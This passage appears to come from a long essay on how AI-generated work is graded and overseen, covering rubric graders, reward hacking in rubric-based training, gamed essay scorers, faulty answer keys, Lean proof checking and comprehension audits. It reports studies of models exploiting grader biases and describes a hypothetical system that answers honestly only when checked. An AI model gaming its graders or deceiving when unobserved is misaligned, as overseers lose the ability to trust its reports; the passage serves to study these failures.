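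Negative wording is another common cause. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a response does not ask the user for more information. While preparing their experiment, Han and Kim tested it on a response made up entirely of such requests, and two graders from different companies marked the criterion as met. One of them did so after correctly explaining that the response failed. Rubric writers can avoid this by describing what an essay should do, or by testing negatively worded criteria on a few obvious cases before using them.

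### Comparing marks with people's verdicts

Only an outside standard can show whether graders are right. In *I've Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, philosophybear got an encouraging result by comparing model rankings with readers' votes in a review contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander. Two Claude models, Haiku and Opus, read 57 of the essays in pairs and marked both essays in each pair out of ten. Each essay appeared in ten pairs, five times in first position. The average ranking correlated at 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Of the five finalists in the sample, four were in the models' top five and the other was 19th.

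Averaging the scores from Haiku and Opus helped here, because the two models seemed to make different mistakes. Haiku, the smaller model, was slightly more accurate. The models got these results without a rubric, from a short prompt that asked for an overall score.

But philosophybear cautions that the votes measure popularity and not "true quality". In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, lay readers and experts preferred opposite passages when the AI had only been prompted, so a grader that predicts lay readers' preferences well could mislead someone who cares about the experts' preferences. The correlation also covers the whole sample, so it is weaker evidence of whether the models could rank the few best essays, which is what decides a prize. The contest had already finished, so its results could in principle have been in the models' training data. Philosophybear thinks this unlikely and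 proposes repeating the test on a contest that is still open.

Lee and colleagues compared their grader with experts, the scientists who had proposed the follow-up research and helped write the rubrics. Each scientist read three AI-written papers without knowing which model had produced them, and the researchers split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms.

| What the scientists judged | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Grader agreed, where covered |
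|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of the experts' judgement that the grading captured. That share was 100% for the goal, 78% for the weaknesses and 48% for quality and impact. The perfect result in the first row is good evidence that a grader can apply conditions an expert has spelled out. It is weaker evidence that the grader can recognise success, because none of the 135 papers met all its conditions. The comparison also starts from the experts' criticisms, so it does not count faults that the grader found and the experts would have rejected.

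In one disputed case, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier research without explaining how it had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this point, and the grader rated the paper highly on both because the paper compared its method with several others by name. The scientist would have agreed that the comparisons were there, but the paper did not use them to support its argument. A literary essay on *Klara and the Sun* can fail in a similar way if it quotes the right sentence and names the right device without connecting either to its interpretation. Another scientist objected that the papers did not tell a story, which is hard to turn into a rubric item.

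Most projects cannot have experts read everything, so they check a sample of the grader's decisions. A random sample finds few of the errors on rare items. Suppose two of 200 essays truly meet an item, and the grader wrongly passes 2% of the others. It will pass about six essays, four of them wrongly. Checking 20 of the 200 decisions at random will on average turn up fewer than one of those four mistakes, while checking the six passes will turn up all of them. It is still necessary to check a smaller sample of the essays the grader failed, because it may also have rejected good work.

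Checkers may also treat a mark differently when they think a machine gave it. Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, reports an experiment by Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts reviewed recommended marks for student work. The researchers told some that an algorithm had produced the marks and others that a person had, although the marks were identical. Experts raised harsh marks more when they believed an AI had given them, and Parker puts the difference between the groups at 22%.

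Neither group was necessarily right, but the label should have made no difference. A scholar checking Penman's grader should therefore mark the disputed passage before seeing the grader's verdict or knowing that there is one. Recchia and colleagues took the same precaution by recording people's answers before showing them the model's.

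## Writing and training to the score

A scholar who checks Penman's grader on a sample of essays may find that good essays usually get high scores. This pattern may not hold for the highest-scoring essay, or for essays revised to score well. The highest scores come partly from the grader's mistakes, and writers who revise for the score can exploit those mistakes without improving the essay.

### Picking the highest score

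Suppose each score is an essay's quality plus the grader's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Taking that standard deviation as one unit, scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The highest of 200 values from a normal distribution is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 200 essays scores about 2.75 × 1.41 = 3.9 units above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average only half of that lead, about 1.9 units, comes from quality.

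In general, the share of the lead that comes from quality is

quality variance / (quality variance + error variance).

| Spread of grader error compared with quality | Winner's score above average | Winner's quality above average |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Equal | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Double | 6.1 | 1.2 |

With a noisier grader, the winning essay therefore has a higher score but is worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that an error that is the same for every essay does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

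The winner in this example is still much better than average. Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one essay in 100 also happens to contain something that makes the grader add six units by mistake. The highest-scoring of 23 essays is then about 1.1 units above average in quality, but the highest-scoring of 200 is only about 0.7 above, because the larger set is much more likely to contain an overrated essay.

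Penman's entrants could also resubmit after seeing their score. If the grader makes fresh errors each time, an entrant can gain by resubmitting almost the same essay. With random errors on 5% of the 176 items, an essay's total varies with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the best of ten near-identical versions would score about 4.5 points above the essay's own average. Real graders are noisy enough for this to matter. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), models revised their work twice using a grader's feedback. About half of the score changes after the second revision were no larger than the differences between the same grader's repeated marks for one submission.

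Penman could remove this advantage by grading each final version several times. Repeated grading would not remove errors the grader makes every time, and an entrant can find those by making small changes and keeping the ones that raise the score. If the changes affect quality and grader error by similar amounts, half of each gain is real. Once the entrant has fixed the obvious weaknesses, further changes might vary only a third as much in quality as in grader error, and then only 1/(1 + 3²), or a tenth, of each gain is real. A score that correlates at 0.71 with quality among ordinary essays, as in the first example, can therefore be a very poor guide to which revision to keep.

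### Perelman's nonsense essays

Automated essay scoring began in the 1960s, when Ellis Page looked for features a computer could count in place of qualities it could not detect. For example, students who choose their words well tend to use more uncommon words, so a program could count those. Later systems combined many such measures and weighted them to match the scores human readers had given to essays.

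Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares automated essay scoring with judging how well read people are by their bookshelves, which works only until people start buying books for show. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates wrote a program that turned up to three keywords into a meaningless essay full of long, rare words. All four scoring systems they could test gave its essays high scores. One was e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) used in practice tests for the GRE, an American exam for graduate-school applicants. E-rater gave 16 of 38 nonsense essays the top score of 6, including one with the sentence "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Fourteen of the 16 were 950 to 999 words long. Perelman had made the essays longer by shuffling together the paragraphs of two of them, because e-rater rewarded length.

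The test-makers responded by building a detector for Babel's essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, report that it distinguished these essays from genuine ones with 100% accuracy. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 responses from real exams, and human graders had already given all 76 the lowest score or marked them unscorable. They also cite an earlier ETS study in which replacing up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80–90% of scores unchanged. But they acknowledge that nonsense is only one way to game the system and that they will rely partly on outsiders to find others.

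Perelman objects that no student could use the program in an exam anyway, and that the real danger is teachers coaching students to pad their essays and memorise rare words, which the detector would not catch. Perelman also complains that an updated e-rater still gave many of the nonsense essays good scores. This objection is weaker, because important exams usually send flagged essays to a human grader. The objection about coaching is stronger, because the detector recognises one program's output but e-rater still rewards the same surface features.

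### Revising for a model judge

A language model is much less likely to score nonsense highly, but it can still overrate work revised to suit it. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model acted as judge, giving scores and written advice, and another copy rewrote the essay. The researchers repeated this five times, using GPT-3.5 for both roles in some runs and GPT-4 in others. Both copies had a rubric covering grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. People with a humanities background used the same rubric to score the originals and every revision, with three readers for each version. No reader saw more than one version from the same series of revisions.

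GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

The gap was clearest when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and human scores for its essays rose in later rounds.

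In a control experiment by Pan and colleagues, another copy of GPT-3.5 saw each essay without the earlier conversation and gave scores close to the human ones. This fits poorly with their suggestion that the judge and the author made the same mistakes because they were the same model, since the new copy had the same weaknesses as the original judge. Seeing the earlier conversation seems to have inflated the scores, perhaps because the judge could see the author taking its advice. If so, using a fresh copy of the grader for every version would remove much of the problem.

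Newer models don't all favor their own work. Alexander had seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, write data-science projects and grade them against a 26-item rubric. On average, models scored their own final work about nine points out of 100 higher than the other models did, but this gap came from the weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave itself 37 points more than the others gave it, while Opus 5.5 gave itself seven fewer and GPT-6 Sol three fewer. These differences only partly reflect how models judge their own work, because strict graders also gave other models low scores.

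Most of the improvement also remained when other models did the grading. When six models that had not written the projects scored them, those revised with feedback averaged 73%, compared with 65% for those revised without it. However, the graders saw only the current version, so the experiment did not test the effect of the shared history that caused trouble in 2024. Their scores also did not reliably reflect serious faults. When Alexander planted seven, one at a time, in a project that had scored well, only the use of simulated data lowered its score substantially.

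In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol revise patent applications over four rounds. With the model in its fastest mode, the average score from a judge rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 when the model received the judge's feedback, and to 6.33 when it received none. A patent attorney scored 22 of the drafts an average of 1.85 points lower than the judge did. The two agreed fairly well about the figures (a correlation of 0.83) but hardly at all about the strength of the legal claims (0.10). Revising to raise this judge's score could therefore improve the figures while doing little for the claims, which define what a patent protects.

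Seeing a judge's comments does not always raise scores. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) found that research papers scored slightly lower when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote them using an AI reviewer's comments than when the models rewrote them a second time without comments.

Clear cases of gaming still occur. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly changed a model's instructions to raise its score from a judge. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, and the program eventually made the model begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. According to Wahi, the judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

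Pan and colleagues had people score every revision, but none of these 2026 experiments did. The experiments show that newer models can still exploit a judge's faults, but not how often human readers would see an essay getting worse as its score rises.

### Rubric scores as a training reward

Training a model on scores has a wider effect than revising one piece of work for a score, because it changes how the model writes from then on. In rubric-based training, a model writes several answers to each request and an automated grader scores them against a rubric. The training algorithm then makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

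In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach a model to write research plans. They took their rubrics from published papers. For each paper, one language model described the problem the researchers had faced and wrote 15 items that a good plan should satisfy, and another model selected the best ten. The grader was a copy of Qwen3-30B, the model they were training. It was no more capable than the model writing the plans, but only the grader was given the rubric. A plan got credit for an item only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as avoiding overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost.

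Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans for 100 research goals from before and after training, with three experts judging each pair. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgements, and its plans scored 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. The experts found the trained model's plans more thorough but less feasible, preferring the original model's plans on feasibility in 64% of judgements. They also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan.

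All three experts favoured the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. This adds little to the 70% figure, because if each expert had independently chosen the trained model's plan 70% of the time, all three would have chosen it for about 34 goals and rejected it for about three. The experts clearly preferred the trained model overall, but there is no sign that they agreed about which of its plans were better.

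The majority verdict of three leading models also had limited agreement with the experts' consensus (kappa 0.297). If the models and the experts each preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, they would agree on about 70% of goals, compared with 58% by chance. This level of agreement may be enough to compare two models over 100 goals, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two plans.

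The training score stopped being informative after about 120 training steps. The grader's scores kept rising, but those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, did not, and the plans had begun to include unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. They note that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use for this check and would need human experts instead.

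### Measuring the gaming

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) warns that a rubric score is bound to rise when a model trains on it, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model's answers improved. In that study, two judges from different model families confirmed the improvement without using the rubric.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) got a worse result in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the rubric items that the grader had just begun to pass and measured the share that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the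 stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as passing an answer that met only half of a two-part item.

A more accurate grader solved only part of the problem. On the medical questions, leading models judging with the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Items that reward an answer for containing something accounted for 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, so the model could gain points by adding more material, including false claims.

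All of these judges were language models, and each training run was done only once. Even so, a bias towards long answers, which is common in such judges, cannot explain why they preferred the untrained model's shorter answers. Length probably explains part of the contrast with the research plans. Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words after early versions grew much longer, and they stopped training before the scores diverged.

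Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted faults in a grader so that they knew what the model could exploit. The grader gave a bonus for particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to collect the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. It learned sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, so a feature that is a fair sign of quality at first can be one of the easiest to exploit. Training without a planted fault raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

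### Defences and their costs

A stronger grader is the most direct defence. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it made about one-seventh as many wrong awards as the weak one and reduced the loss of overall quality by more than half. But the grader has to score every answer during training, and a strong one can cost 20 times as much as a cheap one. Even a strong grader cannot correct a rubric that leaves out something important.

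Developers can hide the rubric from the model. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, when they trained a model to reproduce figures from scientific papers. They wanted the model to learn to do good work instead of satisfying particular rubric items. The trained model outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the test tasks, and human experts preferred its work in cases where the automated judge did. The researchers did not train a comparison model that could see the rubric, so the results do not show what effect hiding it had. Hiding the rubric takes almost no effort, but it is not enough, because Mahmoud and colleagues' models did not see their rubrics either and still learned from the rewards what the grader would pass.

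Items that never affect the reward give better protection, because a model cannot learn to satisfy them from its scores. Penman could similarly leave some of the 176 items out of the score that entrants see. If revisions raised the visible score but not the score on the reserved items, entrants would probably be gaming the rubric. However, entrants would get less feedback, and the reserved items would work only once if Penman then published the results.

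Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a version of this idea that needs no extra grading, in which a random selection of rubric items is ignored at each training step. A stronger judge's scores for a model trained on science questions averaged 50.4% late in training with the full rubric, and 57.4% when about half of the items were dropped at each step. On medical questions, the gain was at most three points, and dropping 60% of the items gave slightly worse results than dropping none. The method slowed the decline in scores but did not stop it. On the science questions, the judge's scores fell 16.4 points from their peak with half of the items dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

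Writing fresh rubrics during training should make any one fault less useful. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) lists several methods that do this, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose it as a next step but have not tested it. Experts take hours to write rubric items, while models can introduce new faults when they write them. In one example from *ImpossibleRubrics*, the available evidence could not settle a medical question, yet a model-written rubric gave a confident false answer 64 points more than an honest one. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair such faults before training begins.

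Negative items can penalise padding and false claims, which rubrics made up mostly of positive items miss. The guidelines in Goel and colleagues' study worked similarly: a plan lost an item if the relevant part was flawed or wasteful. In tests on a smaller model, removing these guidelines from training cut the share of items satisfied from 29.7% to 19.8%. However, the judge used the same guidelines, so this is weak evidence that people would have noticed a similar loss. Negative items also require someone to foresee each fault and describe it clearly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overrate their own work more on negative items than on positive ones, so negative items work better with a grader from another developer.

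A judge can also answer the question before reading the answer it has to mark. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), this reduced the rate at which a judge passed wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. The judge has to write an extra answer each time, and it must be able to work out the answer itself. The method would be less useful for an essay, where a good interpretation may differ from the judge's own, or for a problem that only the system under review can solve.

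When developers cannot prevent gaming, they can try to stop training before the gaming does much damage. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop that does not need a second grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rose as the model learned to meet the rubric, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score in every main run. With the weak grader, the training score kept rising almost to the end, so it could not be used in the same way. But the panel also used the rubric, so the signal cannot be used to detect whether the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

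Human grading that plays no part in training can reveal this, but it takes a lot of expert time and money. Goel and colleagues' expert comparison of research plans took 225 hours for 100 goals, and they were able to do it only once, for one subject. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 for each of 117 rankings, or £17,550 before bonuses. Repeated use also makes the human scores less trustworthy. If developers compare many versions of a model and release the one that people rate highest, its lead will partly reflect the raters' errors. Developers therefore need a separate group of experts to judge the chosen version, and those experts must still be able to tell when the model's work is wrong.

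## Differences between the stand-in and the real case

When an oversight method succeeds on a stand-in task, it has helped particular people, working with a particular model, get closer to answers that someone else could grade. Developers want to conclude that the method will also work on a system whose output nobody can grade. That conclusion is safer if the people in the experiment fell short for the same reason the real overseer would, and if the grading was correct.

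### Kinds of competence gap

An overseer may lack knowledge that the model has, which a textbook or an honest adviser can supply. Other overseers may have the knowledge but too little time to use it, or have both and still be unable to follow the reasoning. If the system is deceptive, the overseer has to check its explanations instead of relying on them for help.

| Why the overseer falls short | Stand-ins that reproduce it | What they leave out |
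|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Exam questions, essays on a novel | Knowledge that no expert has either |
| Too little time | Questions about a long story, with five minutes for each | Far more work than anyone could read |
| Weaker reasoning | Weak models judging stronger ones | Arguments that no person can follow |
| A system that wants to mislead | Models told to defend a false answer | A system that chooses when to mislead |

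A method that works for one kind of competence gap may not work for another. In Bowman and colleagues' reading test, participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them. This helped because they could understand a quotation once they had found it. The same method would do little for someone who had the whole argument in front of them and could not follow it.

Researchers can hide a story from people but cannot make them temporarily worse at logic, so experiments on weaker reasoning tend to use a weak model as the judge. Weak models may make mistakes that people would not. The Klara contest mostly reproduces missing knowledge, but this knowledge takes years to acquire, because people need to have read many fresh and stale readings to tell them apart.

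Deception is the hardest part of the real case to reproduce. In debate experiments, models defend falsehoods at a fixed rate because researchers tell them to. A system with its own reasons to mislead could answer honestly whenever it expected people to check its answers, and lie only when it mattered. Its record of honest answers would then be weak evidence that its next answer was honest.

Honest systems can also make errors that people are bad at noticing. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a test for deceptive behaviour and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test know that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. Experiments in which people plant the errors may not include any like this.

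The most pressing gap at present may be the overseer's lack of time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. It cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code. If this argument is right, the five-minute reading test is closer to current practice than it looks. But the test's participants had a specific question to answer, whereas someone reviewing thousands of lines of code does not know whether there is a problem or where it is.

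### When the marker is outclassed

Every stand-in relies on someone who can still grade the outcome. That person may have written an answer key, an essay rubric, or, as in *Into the Unknown*, the research proposal that AI agents followed up. As models approach the grader's level, the grades become a source of error.

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions. A perfect model scores 95, and a model that repeats all the key's errors scores 100. Even a model that makes three mistakes on the other 95 questions and repeats four of the key's five errors beats the perfect model, with a score of 96. Developers who choose or train models by this score will favour the worse one.

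The same key also becomes less reliable for identifying individual mistakes. The next table assumes 10,000 questions, a key that is wrong on 5% of them, and a model whose errors are unrelated to the key's. It also assumes that when both are wrong on a question, they give different wrong answers.

| Model's true error rate | Answers marked wrong | Of these, actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,400 | 400 (17%) |
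| 5% | 975 | 475 (49%) |
| 1% | 595 | 495 (83%) |

With the weakest model, an answer marked wrong usually is wrong. With the strongest, it is usually right, although nobody has changed the key.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from leading specialists. Without AI, a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had supplied those problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected them, all of those answers turned out to be right.

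If there were three such problems, for example, the score before correction would have been 92% instead of 98%. It is also debatable whether the remaining failure measures skill. The problem gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Its author knew the equation from having made the curve, and the solution involved some play on the question's wording.

The specialists were less accurate than Astra on these problems, but they could still recognise their own mistakes once a disagreement showed them where to look. That is encouraging for methods that rely on people recognising flaws. But when a specialist's solution and a model's answer agree, nobody has a reason to look again, and the two could share an error because some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems. Rechecking everything would take a lot of expert time. According to *Theoretical Physics Benchmark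 (TPBench)* (2025), experts often have to work through a long solution in detail themselves before they can spot its errors.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found faulty marking on a much larger scale. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol on six widely used tests. They attributed 194 to a defective question or answer key, 95 to a grader that had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same value. One question asked for an energy without saying which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

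The corrected scores may be too high, because on four of the tests the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they removed 86 of the 202 questions, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The number of right answers fell from about 96 to about 91, so the score rose because the test had fewer questions. Removing the questions is reasonable if they were defective, but nobody reviewed the questions that the model seemed to have got right, where an incorrect answer key could have marked a wrong answer as right.

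CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed-matter theory, provides stronger evidence because the physicists reviewed all 50 questions. Expert researchers had written the test, but 30 questions still had a defect. The physicists repaired 29 and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Stand-ins also leave out work that nobody can mark. Chandra and colleagues asked for problems whose answers were easy to verify and hard to guess, which they found harder to construct in some areas of physics than in others. They write that human experts still have to choose which questions are worth asking, and that current agents are poor at switching to a more tractable problem when the first proves too hard. They acknowledge that these are impressions, not measurements. Astra's score of 98% measures how well it calculates, which physicists can mark, but not how well it would choose problems.

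### Proofs that software can check

In mathematics, software such as Lean can check a formal proof without being more capable than the model that wrote it. Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work to write. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

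In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* still described the correctness of research-level proofs as hard to establish without expert review. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, far more than experts could review quickly. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean.

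OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. By itself this is weak evidence for formal checking, since there was only one underlying error and more than half of all the manuscripts had no code. The better reason to trust a formal proof is that the checker rejects any step that does not follow, however persuasive the surrounding text is.

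The checker does not settle whether the formal statement is the intended one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as meaningful but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement covered only values of n both above and below 3, it would be true because no such numbers exist, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

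How hard it is to check a statement depends on the definitions behind it. One of OpenAI's papers proves that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, cannot lie in a certain region. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that there is little room for rigging the formal statement, because it is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematical library. By contrast, the company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate definitions. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them, since a wrong definition might well have made the theorem false.

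Code can also prove something other than the paper's main result. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. Somebody also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked Xena's writer to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

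These remaining tasks are usually much easier than checking the proof. A specialist who could not follow a 199-page argument may still be able to read nine lines and say whether they express the right theorem. An essay on *Klara and the Sun* has no short statement that a reader could check instead of the whole essay.

### Research that rests on judgement

Proof checkers let mathematicians break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them, confident that every piece is correct (Quanta Magazine, *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, 2026). Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on whether an AI system is safe is harder to reassemble.

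In one plan, AI agents help to estimate the probability that the next model is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is reassuring, developers deploy that model, which then helps to assess its successor. Nobody can check for such a goal directly, because that would mean giving the model a chance to do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers instead test the model's honesty, examine its internal workings or experiment on weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much weight to give each result as evidence about a secret goal, and combine the results into one estimate.

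The pieces of a mathematical proof fit together by logic, whereas each study of a model's safety only changes the probability that the model is safe. Suppose a study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is not. By the reasoning in Goldman's analysis of second opinions, each reassuring study then triples the odds that the model is safe. Ten such studies multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, if they are independent, but they may all be wrong for the same reason.

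Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, each study is as likely to reassure people about an unsafe model as about a safe one. The ten studies together then multiply the odds by only

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰) ≈ 10.

If the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, the chance that it is unsafe is still 1 in 11, not 1 in 59,050. Another ninety studies of the same kind would not change that. A reviewer who checked the studies one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

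Errors can coincide for reasons other than the agents' shared training. The human reviewers may also share biases, or the whole field may use the same methods. Some of these connections are obvious, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others may be unknown. The connections can also change suddenly. If the new model acquires an ability that many papers had assumed it lacked, those papers all fail together. Developers could rely on a few key papers to keep the calculation simple, but if an agent chose the papers, the developers would have to trust its choice.

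In a milder example from OpenAI's mathematics release, one sign error invalidated three papers. Mathematicians could trace the error's effects because it was clear which papers used the faulty construction. A shared assumption about how AI systems behave may be harder to trace, since it may not appear in any list of references.

The best reply to this argument starts from Bowkis and colleagues' concession that splitting a task can still help if the parts are easier to judge. Forecasters routinely combine evidence that may share errors, and safety engineers have proposed doing so with Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. The calculation above suggests how much such a map could help. If researchers identified the shared assumption and tested it until its chance of being false fell from 10% to 1%, the same ten studies would multiply the odds by almost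 100, which no number of further studies could do if they took the assumption for granted.

The reply works only for assumptions that somebody notices. But the original argument is also incomplete, because Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how strongly the errors would coincide. They suggest experiments that could help, in which one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. The first team would know where the errors were, so this would be another stand-in.

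### Testing people's understanding directly

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the people who oversee real AI research instead of simulating their situation. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They study it, then question the people responsible for it in a meeting much like an oral examination. Those being questioned may use AI to find and display material but not to produce their answers.

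The auditors want to know what people understood when they approved the work, so they give too little notice for anyone to catch up. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The contributors must deeply understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions, and they must know the results well. They do not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field generally understands.

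If the contributors failed, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the contributors show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its permission to release anything. Contributors could appeal, and a failure would not count against them in performance reviews.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If 25% of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits. But finding one failure does not show how common failures are, since 17 audits would still have a 58% chance of finding at least one if only 5% of contributions would fail. These figures are correct only if auditors always recognise poor understanding, which people may be able to hide by preparing well.

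Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. This suggests that people are paying less attention to each line, though it does not show how much anyone understood. They specify the audits in detail but do not report carrying any out. They expect a further benefit because, in earlier research, people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more carefully.

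An audit examines real work, done under real deadlines with the models people actually use, and the auditors do not need an answer key for the research. But they need to be as expert as the people they question, so a gap that affects the whole field would affect them too. People can also understand work that is wrong. In Ma and colleagues' study, none of the people who had built a model with meaningless accuracy had noticed the problem, though some could explain their work well. Contributors also do not have to explain the causes of a model's behaviour, which matter a great deal in deciding whether it is safe. Audits are therefore better suited to finding gaps caused by lack of time or attention than errors that no expert would recognise.

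### The case for stand-ins

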